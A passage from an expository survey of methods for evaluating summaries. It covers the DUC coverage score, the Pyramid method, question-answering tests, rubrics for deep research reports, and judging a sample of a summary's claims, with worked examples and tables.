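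Raters are most likely to be wrong together when they have all missed the same evidence. Zhou and colleagues showed raters passages and table entries that software had retrieved for each claim, and told them to judge only from those. The full reports averaged about 35,000 tokens. If the software missed a passage that supported a claim, all three raters could follow their instructions correctly and agree that the claim was unsupported, even though the report supported it.

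Payment can also encourage raters to agree for the wrong reasons. Gillick and Liu told workers they would reject scores that deviated from other workers' average. Wang and colleagues paid their freelance reviewers 50 cents for each pair they ranked the same way as the combined ranking. These rules discourage random answers but also reward raters for guessing what others will say. A reviewer who notices an error the others missed may lose money by reporting it.

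To measure accuracy, researchers need some claims whose correct ratings they already know, like the planted errors in Krishna and colleagues' screening test. Without such claims, they can still treat a disagreement as a reason to check the source again. Zhou and colleagues had their raters discuss claims that had received both a 1 and a 5 until they reached a consensus, but a mistake that all three raters had made would not have been discussed.

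## Can human-written reference summaries stand in for the sources?

Researchers can have a few people read the sources and write reference summaries. Raters then compare each system's summary with the references instead of reading the sources themselves. Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues report in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference* that each set of documents at DUC 2006 held 25 news articles. At 720 words per article, the typical length a year earlier, a set takes about 76 minutes to read, while its four 250-word references take about four minutes. The references also stay usable for years, so raters can score a new system without anyone rereading the articles.

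### The DUC coverage score

From 2001 to 2004, DUC raters compared each summary with a single reference. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, describe the procedure as it stood in 2003:

1. A person reads every document in a set and writes a 100-word reference.
2. Software splits the reference into units about the size of a clause.
3. Software splits the summary under evaluation into sentences.
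4. For each unit of the reference, a rater marks all the sentences in the summary that express any of its facts.
5. The rater estimates how much of the unit's meaning those sentences express together: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.
6. The coverage score is the average of these percentages over all the units.

If a reference has five units and the rater answers 100, 60, 20, 0 and 0, the summary scores 0.36.

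The rater did not have to be the person who had read the documents. According to NIST (2002), raters in one phase of the 2002 evaluation scored summaries against references they had written themselves. In another phase, raters had neither written the reference nor selected the documents.

Even people who had read all the articles scored low on coverage. *Automatic Text Summarization of Newswire* (Nenkova, 2005) reports that for 100-word summaries at DUC 2004, the eight human writers averaged 0.38 to 0.50 and the automatic summarizers 0.05 to 0.30. Scores also depended on the subject, ranging from 0.10 for a set of articles about the controversy over North Korea's nuclear program to 0.49 for a set about a suicide bombing at a Jerusalem market. Nenkova suggests that a bombing raises obvious questions, such as where it happened, who did it and how many people died, so writers tend to pick the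 same facts.

Using only one reference made the scores erratic. In the 2003 data, some human-written summaries scored as low as 0.1 and some machine-written ones as high as 0.5. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, add that some systems lost marks for including highly relevant content that the one reference lacked. Raters also had trouble deciding whether a unit matched, partly because the software produced units ranging from noun phrases to complex sentences.

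### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau designed the Pyramid method to use the differences between reference summaries. Several people summarize the same documents, and a fact counts for more if more of their summaries include it.

An annotator first looks for similar sentences in different references, then for the parts of those sentences that mean the same thing. Each shared meaning becomes a content unit, which is never longer than a clause. The annotator labels the unit in plain English and weights it by the number of references that express it. Nenkova and Passonneau illustrate this with four references about the 1988 bombing of a passenger jet over Lockerbie, Scotland.

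| Reference | What its sentence says | Two Libyans were accused of the bombing | The indictment was in 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | In 1998, two Libyans indicted in 1991 had still not left Libya | Yes | Yes |
| B | A 1991 indictment charged two Libyans with blowing up the jet | Yes | Yes |
| C | Libya spent ten years harboring two Libyans whom the US and Britain accused of the bombing | Yes | No |
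| D | Two Libyan suspects were indicted in 1991 | Yes | Yes |
| Weight | | 4 | 3 |

Reference D's sentence doesn't mention Lockerbie, so the annotator relies on the rest of the summary to know what the indictment was for. The remaining parts of the four sentences contribute to nine other units. Four 100-word references yield about 34 to 40 distinct units in all, and ten yield about 60.

The Pyramid method gets its name from the shape the units form when sorted by weight. Only a few facts appear in every reference, while many appear in just one, so the tiers get wider toward the bottom.

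To score a new summary, a rater finds which of the pyramid's units it expresses. The score compares the total weight of those units with the most that a summary containing the same number of units could earn:

pyramid score = *D* / *Max*

*D* = 1 × *D*₁ + 2 × *D*₂ + … + *n* × *D*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of references and *D*ᵢ is the number of units of weight *i* in the summary. A unit that is not in the pyramid has weight zero. To find *Max*, the rater fills an imaginary summary from the top tier down until it has as many units as the real one. If the real summary has *X* units, the pyramid has *T*ᵢ units of weight *i*, and *j* is the lowest weight needed, then

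*Max* = (sum of *i* × *T*ᵢ over all weights above *j*) + *j* × (*X* − number of units with weights above *j*)

Suppose a pyramid built from four references has two units of weight 4, four of weight 3, and others of lower weight. A summary has six units. Five have weights 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the sixth is absent from the pyramid, so it counts as 0. The total weight is 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13. The best six-unit summary would contain both units of weight 4 and all four of weight 3, so *Max* is 4 × 2 + 3 × (6 − 2) = 20. The score is 13 / 20, or 0.65.

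Different summaries can get the same top score. An ideal four-unit summary would contain both units of weight 4 and any two of the four units of weight 3. There are six ways to choose those two, so six summaries with different content would all score 1. Under DUC's coverage score, at most one of them could match a given reference exactly.

This version of the score penalizes unmatched content. If the example summary left out its unmatched unit, it would have five units, the maximum would fall to 17, and its score would rise to 0.76. Raters found it hard to count the units in material that had no counterpart in the pyramid, so for DUC 2005 the organizers added a modified score, which bases *Max* on the average number of units in the references. If the references in the example average seven units, the maximum is 20 plus one unit of weight 2, or 22. The summary then scores 13 / 22, or 0.59,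 with or without the unmatched unit.

At DUC 2005, systems' average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.96. The organizers used only the modified score in 2006.

### Reliability and the number of references

Annotators make judgments both when they build a pyramid and when they match summaries to it. To test the first step, Nenkova and Passonneau each built a pyramid from the same four references about Philippine Airlines. Their agreement on how to assign words to units was 0.81 (Krippendorff's alpha). Switching pyramids changed one summary's score from 0.82 to 0.74 and the other three scores by 0.03 or less. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the two annotators had invented the method and tested it on only one set of references.

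Matching was less consistent when less experienced people did it. At DUC 2005, 26 conference participants and other volunteers matched summaries under time pressure, and two people independently matched all 27 summaries for each of six document sets. Nenkova and colleagues report alphas of 0.49 to 0.68 for pairs' agreement on which units they found. The scores agreed better, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.95, partly because finding different units can produce similar totals. But a pair's scores for the same summary still differed by about 0.06 on average, which Nenkova and colleagues treat as the smallest meaningful difference between two summaries. Changing the rater could therefore create or hide a difference of that size.

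To find out how many references a pyramid needs, Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten human-written summaries for each of three document sets. They treated the scores from nine references as correct and checked how often using fewer references changed the result of comparing two summaries.

| References in the pyramid | Wrong verdict on a pair | Clearly better summary scored clearly worse | Rank correlation with nine references |
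| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 8% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 26% | 3% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 18% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |

Wrong verdicts include calling two equally good summaries different and missing a real difference. The last column shows how closely the ranking of five summaries matched the ranking based on nine references. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that four or five references give the best balance between effort and stability.

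Using fewer references can inflate a summary's score. One summary about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three references but 0.52 against nine. It left out, among other things, the airline's talks with Cathay Pacific and their collapse. Those facts had fairly low weights when there were only three references, but many of the later reference writers included them.

Teufel and van Halteren had concluded that 20 to 30 references were necessary. Nenkova and colleagues attribute the difference to a stricter standard, in which rankings had to be nearly identical even among summaries with almost the same scores. If six systems score from 0.64 to 0.69 and a new set of references reverses their order, the rank correlation is −1, but no score has changed by more than 0.05. Under the Pyramid method, all six would count as equally good both times.

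The recommendation to use four or five reference summaries comes from work on 100-word summaries of about ten news articles. Writers summarizing a novel or a hundred research papers have far more material to choose from, so their summaries may overlap less and more of them may be needed, but none of these studies tested that.

### Cheaper versions

Full pyramids take a lot of work. For DUC 2006, six people at four institutions built 20 of them and reviewed one another's work, and 22 research groups did the matching. In 2005 and 2006, experts extracted an average of 105 weighted units per document set, and raters had to look for all of them in each summary. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, designed a version that crowd workers could do.

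Two workers each take eight short factual statements from every reference. After the researchers remove duplicates within each reference, about 51 statements remain for a topic with four references. They choose 32 at random, and five workers judge whether each one can be inferred from the summary. The majority decides, ties count as absent, and the score is the share of the 32 statements judged present.

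A fact that appears in several references is more likely to be drawn, sometimes more than once, so important facts get more influence without anyone having to merge equivalent statements or assign weights. But the draw depends partly on chance. In some topics, the 32 statements missed important information, and systems that had included it lost credit.

Building the statement list cost $4.80 per topic. Judging cost $5.40 per system per topic, or $108 to evaluate one system on 20 topics. These figures don't include reading the documents or writing the references, which NIST had already paid for. The systems' scores correlated with full Pyramid scores at 0.81 on ten topics from 2005 and 0.74 on 20 topics from 2006. Experts' overall ratings of the summaries correlated with the Pyramid scores at 0.81 and 0.60, respectively. Using three workers per statement instead of five would have saved money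 but lowered the correlations by 0.06 to 0.08.

Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, kept the human-written units but automated the step of checking whether a summary contains them. They took a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another (natural language inference) and trained it further on human judgments of whether summaries contained particular units. Someone still has to write the units, but only once per document set, and software can then score any number of new summaries.

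They also tried having software write the units by breaking each reference sentence into short statements built around its verbs. In an intermediate version, people write the units only for sentences the software is likely to handle badly. The table shows correlations with official Pyramid scores from TAC 2008 and 2009, where every document set had four references. For comparison, it includes ROUGE-2, a common automatic score that counts two-word sequences shared with the references.

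| Who writes the units | Ranking of systems, 2008 and 2009 | Ranking of summaries of the same documents, 2008 and 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.77, 0.83 |
| People for half the sentences, software for the rest | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.76, 0.82 |
| Software | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.71, 0.78 |
| No units (ROUGE-2) | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.63, 0.71 |

Automation works well for ranking systems on average. It is less reliable for picking the best of several summaries of the same documents, and human-written units help most with that task.

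The fully automatic version did worst on single-sentence references packed with detail. One such sentence said that the Netherlands midfielder Wesley Sneijder had joined the French club Nice on a free transfer. People wrote five units from it, including that he is a midfielder and that he comes from the Netherlands. The software produced only two, because the sentence has only one main verb. On this dataset, the software's correlation for individual summaries was 0.51, compared with 0.74 for human-written units.

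Language models can also write units, but these only partly match the ones people write. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) compared GPT-4's units with human-written ones on three datasets. Recall (how much of the human-written units GPT-4 captured) was 0.52 to 0.61, and precision (how much of GPT-4's output matched the human-written units) was 0.61 to 0.69.

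Many newer datasets have only one reference per document, so units can't be weighted by agreement among references. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) applied the crowdsourced approach to such a dataset of news articles. The researchers extracted every unit they could, up to 16 per reference and about 10.5 on average, and had four workers check each summary for those units.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, did this on a larger scale. The researchers themselves split 2,500 references into about 21,800 atomic content units, which are facts so small that splitting them further would not make a rater's decision any clearer. Crowd workers then judged whether each unit appeared in a system's summary. The resulting benchmark, RoSE, contains judgments of 22,000 summaries from 28 systems. The researchers' share of the work took more than 150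 hours, or roughly three and a half minutes per reference.

A summary's basic score is the share of the reference's units that it contains. Since longer summaries have room for more units, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also calculate a second score. If a summary has *s* words, its reference has *r*, and *s* is larger, then

normalized score = basic score × *e*^((1 − *s*/*r*)/α)

The constant α, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, sets the size of the penalty. The researchers chose it so that scores no longer correlated with length. The penalty can change which system scores higher. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and covered 44.5% of the units, while BRIO's averaged 70 words and covered 44.0%. After the penalty, BRIO scored 37.2 and GSum scored 34.9.

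Krippendorff's alpha for the workers' matching was 0.75, compared with 0.49 for crowd workers' ratings in *SummEval*. But the matching task was easier, because workers only had to judge whether a fact was in a summary, not whether it was important enough to include. With one reference and no weights, the main event counts the same as a minor detail, and one writer decides what matters. The results also can't be checked against a full Pyramid score, which would require several references.

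### What references miss

Raters who have only the references, like those in the study by Demeter and colleagues, cannot tell whether a statement missing from the references is true or made up. DUC raters separately judged whether unmatched sentences contained relevant material, but their answers did not count toward the coverage score. True and made-up additions lower the original Pyramid score equally, and neither counts in the modified score. A summary could falsely add that the Lockerbie suspects had confessed without changing its modified score, unless that sentence displaced real content.

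Raters may also miss errors in content that does match. Shapira and colleagues told workers to ignore minor differences between a unit and the summary. Passonneau and colleagues describe a DUC 2006 unit labeled "The Concorde crossed the Atlantic in less than 4 hours". In two of the four references, the flight took about three and a half hours, and in the other two it took less than four. A summary that put the flight at two hours would be wrong but would still fit the label.

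The score also treats each unit independently. A summary can therefore get credit for the right facts even if it connects them wrongly, for instance by reversing cause and effect, unless the connection is itself a unit.

Someone also has to read the sources to write the references. Four writers would need about 23 hours in total to read a 90,000-word novel, and about 165 hours to read a hundred research papers. Since one reader can judge many summaries, references save reading time only when there are many raters or when new systems keep needing evaluation. They make sense for a benchmark that researchers will use for years, but someone who commissions four references to check one summary of one book would pay for four readings instead of one.

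### When machine summaries rival the references

A reference can be useful even if some of the summaries compared with it are better. The Pyramid method assumes only that the reference writers are about equally capable and that the facts many of them choose are important. But a summary gets no credit for an important point that all the writers missed. This is more likely to affect the results as systems improve.

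Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tested whether raters prefer the summaries that best match the references. Crowd workers scored summaries of 100 news articles on a scale of 1 to 5 in three ways: without seeing the article, with the article, and by similarity to the reference. The last column shows the share of the reference's atomic units that appear in each system's summaries.

| Summaries by | Without the article | With the article | Similarity to the reference | Reference units covered |
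| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% |
| Reference writers | 2.85 | 2.94 | | |

GPT-3 came first when raters didn't use the references and last when they did. Raters liked the references least of all. Poor references may explain these results. The references were highlights from a dataset of news articles and averaged only 55 words. BART and BRIO had also been trained to produce similar summaries, which would help them in any comparison with the references.

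The raters' judgments are suspect too. Across 12 systems, including BART and BRIO but not GPT-3, scores given with the article correlated at 0.93 with scores given without it, and at 0.88 with summary length. The raters may have preferred longer summaries and paid little attention to the article. But length doesn't explain why they preferred GPT-3 to BART, since both systems' summaries averaged 69.5 words. The experiment gives no strong reason to trust either ranking.

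Other evidence suggests that many references in common datasets are unreliable. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) had people check summaries of several kinds of text for hallucinations. In summaries of multiple news articles, they found 62 sentences with hallucinations in the human-written summaries and 5 in GPT-4's. For single news articles, the counts were 13 and 8. If a false statement in a reference becomes a content unit, a system loses marks for correctly leaving it out. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found that even well-paid freelance writers might not do significantly better than language models, and concluded that treating references as the truth may be too restrictive.

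Human-written and model-written summaries also received similar ratings in *References Matter* (2025). Three graduate students in computational linguistics scored summaries of 48 documents in 12 genres, without knowing who had written them. Human-written summaries averaged 4.22 out of 5 for relevance and 4.48 for consistency with the source, while Claude 3.5 averaged 4.26 and 4.48. When systems are this close, the choice of reference can determine which one ranks higher. *References Matter* found that ROUGE rankings based on a single reference often changed when researchers substituted another plausible one. Of the recent summarization papers it surveyed, 79% used ROUGE.

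Writing references more carefully seems to help. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues commissioned new human-written summaries and compared them with those of five models from early 2026. On all five datasets, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness was larger with the new summaries than with the original references. This may be partly because the models could not have seen the new summaries in training. Still, the result suggests that human references did poorly in earlier studies partly because of the particular references used, and not because of a limit on what people can write. A dataset's existing references may therefore not be good enough to judge current models.

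Some researchers have started using language models to write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) did so because the original references in its datasets were poor, and because an earlier study had found that raters preferred model-written summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time. People then don't have to read the sources, but their reading was the reason to trust the references. Agreement among several model-written references would also be weaker evidence of importance than agreement among people, since *References Matter* found that models' summaries vary less than human ones. If all the models overlook the same event in a novel, a rater working from their references can't tell that it is missing.

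## Can a list of questions stand in for the sources?

A rater comparing a summary with a reference has to decide whether two differently worded texts mean the same thing. A list of questions replaces that decision with a reading test. Someone who knows the sources writes questions and answers about their main points. Raters see only the summary and try to answer the questions, and the summary's score is the share they get right. This score mainly measures coverage, because raters usually can't answer a question about something the summary leaves out.

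### How the test works

Clarke and Lapata (2010), in *Discourse Constraints for Document Compression*, worked out a version that later studies adapted. Their software shortened documents by deleting words from sentences, but the same steps work for summaries:

1. Two people separately read the source and write up to ten factual questions each, with answers.
2. They compare and revise their questions until they agree on one list.
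3. A rater reads the shortened text without seeing the source.
4. The rater types an answer to each question in turn and can look back at the text.
5. The website locks each answer, since later questions can give away earlier answers.
6. The researchers mark the answers against the agreed ones and average the marks.

Each rater saw only one version of a document, so nobody could carry over an answer from a better version.

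Suppose the source is a long report on a bridge collapse, and a rater who has read only a summary of it gives these answers:

| Question | Correct answer | Rater's answer | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What brought the bridge down? | A flood | A flood | 1 |
| Who had warned about it, and when? | Its engineer, in 2011 | Its engineer | 0.5 |
| How many people died? | 14 | 40 | 0 |
| Why had the city delayed repairs? | It had spent the money on a ring road | The money went on a road | 1 |
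| Who paid for the new bridge? | The national government | Don't know | 0 |

The summary scores 2.5 / 5, or 0.5. It gets 0 both for giving the wrong death toll and for leaving out who paid for the new bridge, so the score does not distinguish false statements from omissions.

In a quicker variant, the rater also sees the correct answer and decides whether the summary contains it. Clarke and Lapata describe an earlier evaluation, SUMMAC, that worked this way. The person who had written the questions compared each summary with the answers and marked each answer correct, partially correct or missing.

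The two variants measure different things. Raters who don't know the answers are in the position of ordinary readers, so a confusing summary loses marks even if it contains the information. Raters who have the answers don't need to guess, but because they know what to look for, they may read an answer into a vague sentence.

### Three studies with hidden answers

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) applied the test to one-sentence summaries of news articles. *Hierarchical Transformers for Multi-Document Summarization* (Liu and Lapata, 2019) used it on summaries of large sets of web pages. Both papers gave half marks for partly correct answers.

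| Study | Source texts | Questions | Raters | Systems' scores | Human-written version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarke and Lapata | 6 documents | 5 to 8 per document | 116 in total | 51%, 52%, 71% | 85% |
| Narayan and colleagues | 50 articles | 100 | 5 per summary | 16%, 21%, 31%, 46% | 97% |
| Liu and Lapata | 20 sets of web pages | 57 | 5 per summary | 32%, 36%, 43%, 54% | Not tested |

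In the two later studies, every difference between the systems' scores on the test was statistically significant except the one between 16% and 21%.

The scores for human-written versions are harder to interpret. Clarke and Lapata did not have any group answer the questions from the full documents, so the missing 15% could be information that people had deleted or answers that raters overlooked. People also kept about 70% of the words across the full test set, while the systems kept 60 to 62%. The 97% in the 2018 study is weak evidence of the quality of the human summaries, because the researchers wrote the questions from those summaries.

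Writing questions from a reference summary saves a lot of reading. In Liu and Lapata's data, a set of web pages averaged 525 paragraphs, or roughly 27,600 words, which would take almost two hours to read, while the reference averaged about 105 words. But questions written from the reference don't cover whatever it left out.

In the 2018 study, a system that copied from each article the sentence most similar to the reference scored 16%, while a system that wrote its own sentences scored 31%. When raters compared summaries with the article in front of them, they liked the two systems about equally. The copied sentences may have been informative but answered questions that weren't on the list.

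Once someone has written a list of questions, other researchers can reuse it. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) tested new systems on two news datasets using documents and questions from earlier studies.

### Lists with the answers shown

In *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), writers read 252 documents of about 4,800 words each. For each document, they wrote three summaries, at 20%, 10% and 5% of its length, and a list of about 15 questions with answers. Raters then marked, yes or no, whether a summary stated, heavily implied or logically entailed each answer. Three raters from a pool of 287 people who had not written any of the summaries judged each output.

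These raters had already read the source because they also rated the summaries for coverage and other qualities, so the yes-or-no check saved them no reading. Someone else could still use the lists without the documents. Costa-jussà and colleagues did not use the question-answer pairs in their results and left using them to score summaries for later work.

Their sample list, for a government report on payment systems, shows how strongly such scores depend on length. According to the writer's notes, the longest human-written summary answered all 15 questions, the middle one 12 and the shortest 6, although the instructions were to keep all the core ideas in every version. A short summary that scores 40% may therefore be good for its length.

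*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses much narrower questions. Software finds each verb in a reference summary, and a crowd worker writes questions about who did what, to whom, when and so on. Two other workers check each question. This method produced 8,652 question-answer pairs from 500 reference summaries of news articles, or about 17 per summary. The same summaries had yielded about 11 atomic content units each.

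The smaller pieces allow partial credit. One reference said a British firm had developed a malaria vaccine. A system's summary said the vaccine had taken 30 years to develop but didn't mention the firm. That summary gets no credit for the unit "British firm developed the vaccine", but it does get credit for the question about what was developed. In 21% of cases, a summary contained the answers to only some of the questions about a verb.

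The two workers checking a question agreed 90.7% of the time. For 50 articles and ten systems, three workers then judged whether each answer was in the summary. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74, about the same as for atomic units. At Zhang and colleagues' pay rates, writing questions cost about $2.40 per reference, before checking, and judging cost about $4.60 per summary. Workers saw the reference summary but did not need the article.

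Zhang and colleagues adapted the length penalty used for atomic units and added a penalty for repetition. One small language model, which sometimes got stuck repeating itself, averaged 273 tokens per summary, compared with 58 for the references. The penalties moved it from fourth of ten to last.

### Checklists for research reports

A deep research report is a long report with citations that an AI system writes after searching many documents. Since each system finds its own sources, evaluators write a list, usually called a rubric, of what a good report should contain.

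Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, collected 101 requests and 2,593 criteria for judging the answers. For each request, one expert wrote the criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made final changes. (These were people with a strong technical background working on familiar subjects, not necessarily specialists.) Some criteria cover things the request never mentions. An explanation of a medical treatment, for example, might have to include side effects. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors:

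score = sum of (weight × degree met) / sum of positive weights

Each criterion counts as 1 if the report fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it misses it. Suppose the positive weights are 5, 4, 3 and 2. A report fully meets the criteria weighted 5 and 3, partly meets the one weighted 4 and misses the one weighted 2. It scores (5 + 3 + 0.5 × 4) / 14, or 0.71. If it also makes an error weighted −4, the score falls to 6 / 14, or 0.43.

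The project took more than 2,800 hours of human work, about 28 hours per request and over an hour per criterion. Later projects rely more on software to write the criteria. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 criteria that software extracted from expert-written articles and people then revised. Experts spent over 400 hours reviewing them, or about two and a half minutes each. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) generated the 44,102 criteria in *DRBench Pro* automatically from Wikipedia, about 306 per request.

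Lists that software writes or expands may be less dependable. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and reword the expert criteria, agreement between human and AI judges fell by 15 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), software generated three separate rubrics for each programming task. Switching rubrics changed scores about four times as much as judging again with the same one. That study was about code, but it suggests that repeated judging with one generated list can make scores look more stable than they are.

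Language models usually apply these lists, and researchers use human judgments to check them. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, nine experts judged 303 reports. Their agreement with three AI judges, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when judges could also answer "partially". Macro F1 weights every verdict equally, however common it is. Part of the drop comes from adding a third verdict, since random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three.

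Agreement also depends on the report. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two AI judges on 2,793 verdicts and found 78.5% agreement, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest of three systems and 0.40 for the best, so the judges applied the checklist least consistently to the best system's reports.

Some evaluations combine checklists with broader judgments. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) adds five scores for general qualities to its yes-or-no checks. In *CompareDR* (2026), an AI evaluator audited reports individually and compared them in pairs. It matched 69 of 80 human preferences.

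### Who decides what to ask

Two people who know a subject may write different lists of questions, so Clarke and Lapata kept only questions that both writers accepted and dropped documents with too few. Their question-answering experiment used only six of the 31 documents in their test set.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *RubricAtlas*) measured how much evaluation results depend on the choice of expert. They grouped 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types and used language models to extract the recurring questions for each type. A typical report addressed only 54% of the questions for its type. When they kept only the questions addressed by one expert report for each task, AI systems' scores rose by 10.5 points out of 100, and the systems' ranking changed considerably (Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the ranking from the full list). About half of the rise occurred because a single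 report tends to address the more common questions, which the systems also handle better.

Combining three expert reports covered 79% of the questions, and combining ten covered 96%. Financial analysts may share more conventions than people writing about novels do, so other subjects could need more reports. How often experts ask a question is also an imperfect guide to its importance, since a question that only one expert asked may matter most.

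### Guesses and vague questions

Raters sometimes know an answer before they read the summary. One question in the 2018 news study asked who would stand for the Conservatives in the 2016 London mayoral election. Anyone who had followed the election could answer "Zac Goldsmith" without reading the summary.

A control group that gets the questions but no text can show how common this is. Clarke and Lapata describe an experiment by Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992) that included one. It used four passages from a business school admissions test, each with eight multiple-choice questions. With five options per question, random guessing would get 20% right, and prior knowledge could raise that. If raters score *g* without a summary and *s* with one, a simple correction is

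corrected score = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If raters answer 20% of the questions correctly without the summary and 60% with it, the corrected score is 50%. None of the three later studies reported such a control. In the 2018 study, raters scored lowest with the copied sentences, answering only 16% of the questions correctly, which suggests that guessing was limited there. Prior knowledge could be a much bigger problem for a famous novel.

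The instructions for *LCFO* told writers to avoid questions that people could answer from general knowledge. Even so, its sample list includes a question about how financial education could help people use electronic payments safely. Most people could guess the answer, which is that learners would know how to use the systems safely, protect themselves from financial harm and get help if something went wrong.

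Vague questions can also let a poor summary score well. Liu and Lapata asked, "What is the Melanesian Whistler?" One system's summary described the Australian golden whistler instead, but a rater could still answer "a species of bird" and probably earn the summary some credit. Their second question, about where the bird lives, was harder. Their own system placed it in Fiji, while the correct answer was the Loyalty Islands, Vanuatu and Vanikoro.

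Wording the criteria precisely helps somewhat. Adding short examples to the criteria in *ResearchRubrics* raised agreement between human and AI judges by one to four points. *RubricAtlas* also lists substitutes that don't count. For instance, if a criterion requires comparing a company with named competitors, a comparison with the industry average gets no credit.

### Errors nobody asked about

A false statement affects the score only if it leads raters to a wrong answer. For an article about Goldsmith's candidacy, one system wrote that he had been elected mayor of London. The two questions were who would stand for the Conservatives and in which election. A rater could answer both correctly from that summary, even though its main point was false.

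Liu and Lapata's examples include two summaries of the same sources about a historic site in Maine. One gives 1982 as the year the site joined the National Register of Historic Places, and the other gives 1983. At least one must be wrong, but none of the questions was about the date.

Negative criteria, like those in *ResearchRubrics*, can catch errors that the list's writers anticipated. *RubricAtlas* tried ten more general rules for spotting flaws such as bad calculations and unsupported claims. Two AI judges applied these rules to the same reports, and one found 11,956 violations while the other found 6,719. The median kappa across the ten rules was 0.16, compared with 0.71 for judging whether required content was present. *RubricAtlas* left these flaw counts out of the reports' scores.

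## Is it enough to judge some of a summary's claims?

A rater has to check the summary's own claims against the source to find errors that no question list covers. A 200-word summary has about 20 claims, and each may require a separate search. Krishna and colleagues tested whether judging claim by claim is worth this effort and looked for ways to reduce it.

### Clauses instead of whole summaries

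The researchers compared two ways of scoring faithfulness on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. People wrote some of the summaries, and language models from 2020 to 2022 wrote the rest. For whole-summary scores, three raters each gave the summary one number, out of 100 for stories and out of 5 for articles. For clause scores, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation. Three raters then marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was the share of supported clauses.

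The table shows how much raters' scores for the same summary varied (the average standard deviation on a 100-point scale).

| Summaries of | Whole-summary scores | Clause scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The last row is there because the models copied heavily from the biomedical articles. For half of the summaries, Krishna and colleagues blocked the models from repeating any six-word sequence from the source. Clause scores varied more for these summaries, probably because copied sentences are easier to find in the source.

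Part of the improvement comes from averaging 20 answers, which hides disagreements about individual clauses. If one rater wrongly rejects only a clause about the heroine's job and another wrongly rejects only a clause about her home town, they give the summary the same score. All three raters gave the same answer on 82% of clauses about stories and 74% of clauses about articles (Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 and 0.53). Different people also did the two kinds of rating, so some of the improvement may come from the raters rather than the method.

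Both methods rank the systems in the same order, but clause scores give more precise results from the same number of summaries. They also show where the errors are, so someone else can check them.

### Judging half the claims

Partial annotation means judging only some of a summary's claims and estimating its score from them. Krishna and colleagues simulated it by keeping a random share of each rater's existing answers and recalculating the scores, which they repeated 1,000 times. With half the answers, the rank correlation with the full scores (Kendall's tau) was between 0.78 and 0.89. The spread between raters rose by 30 to 40%, about as expected, since halving the number of independent answers increases the standard deviation of their average by 41% (a factor of √2). On the biomedical summaries, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a wider spread than whole-summary scores did.

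The correlation makes partial annotation look better than it would be with a single rater. Each of the three raters got a different random half of the claims, so on average only one claim in eight went unjudged, compared with one in two for a single rater. The partial scores also came from the same answers as the full scores, so any rater mistakes were in both.

Partial annotation also saves less time than it seems to, because the rater still has to read the source. The stories take about 20 minutes to read, and in a later experiment Krishna and colleagues' raters typically took about 40 seconds per clause. At that rate, judging 10 claims instead of 20 saves about 7 minutes out of 34. With a 90,000-word novel, even if each claim took five minutes to check, judging 10 fewer would save only 50 minutes out of nearly seven and a half hours, so it makes little sense to skip half the claims after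 reading the whole book.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a summary has *N* claims, *k* of them false, and a rater judges *m* chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the false claims is

P(miss all) = C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 2 of 20 claims are false and the rater judges 10, this comes to 10/20 × 9/19, or 24%. The table gives the chance of missing every error in a summary of 20 claims.

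| False claims | 5 judged | 10 judged | 15 judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| 4 | 28% | 4% | 0.1% |

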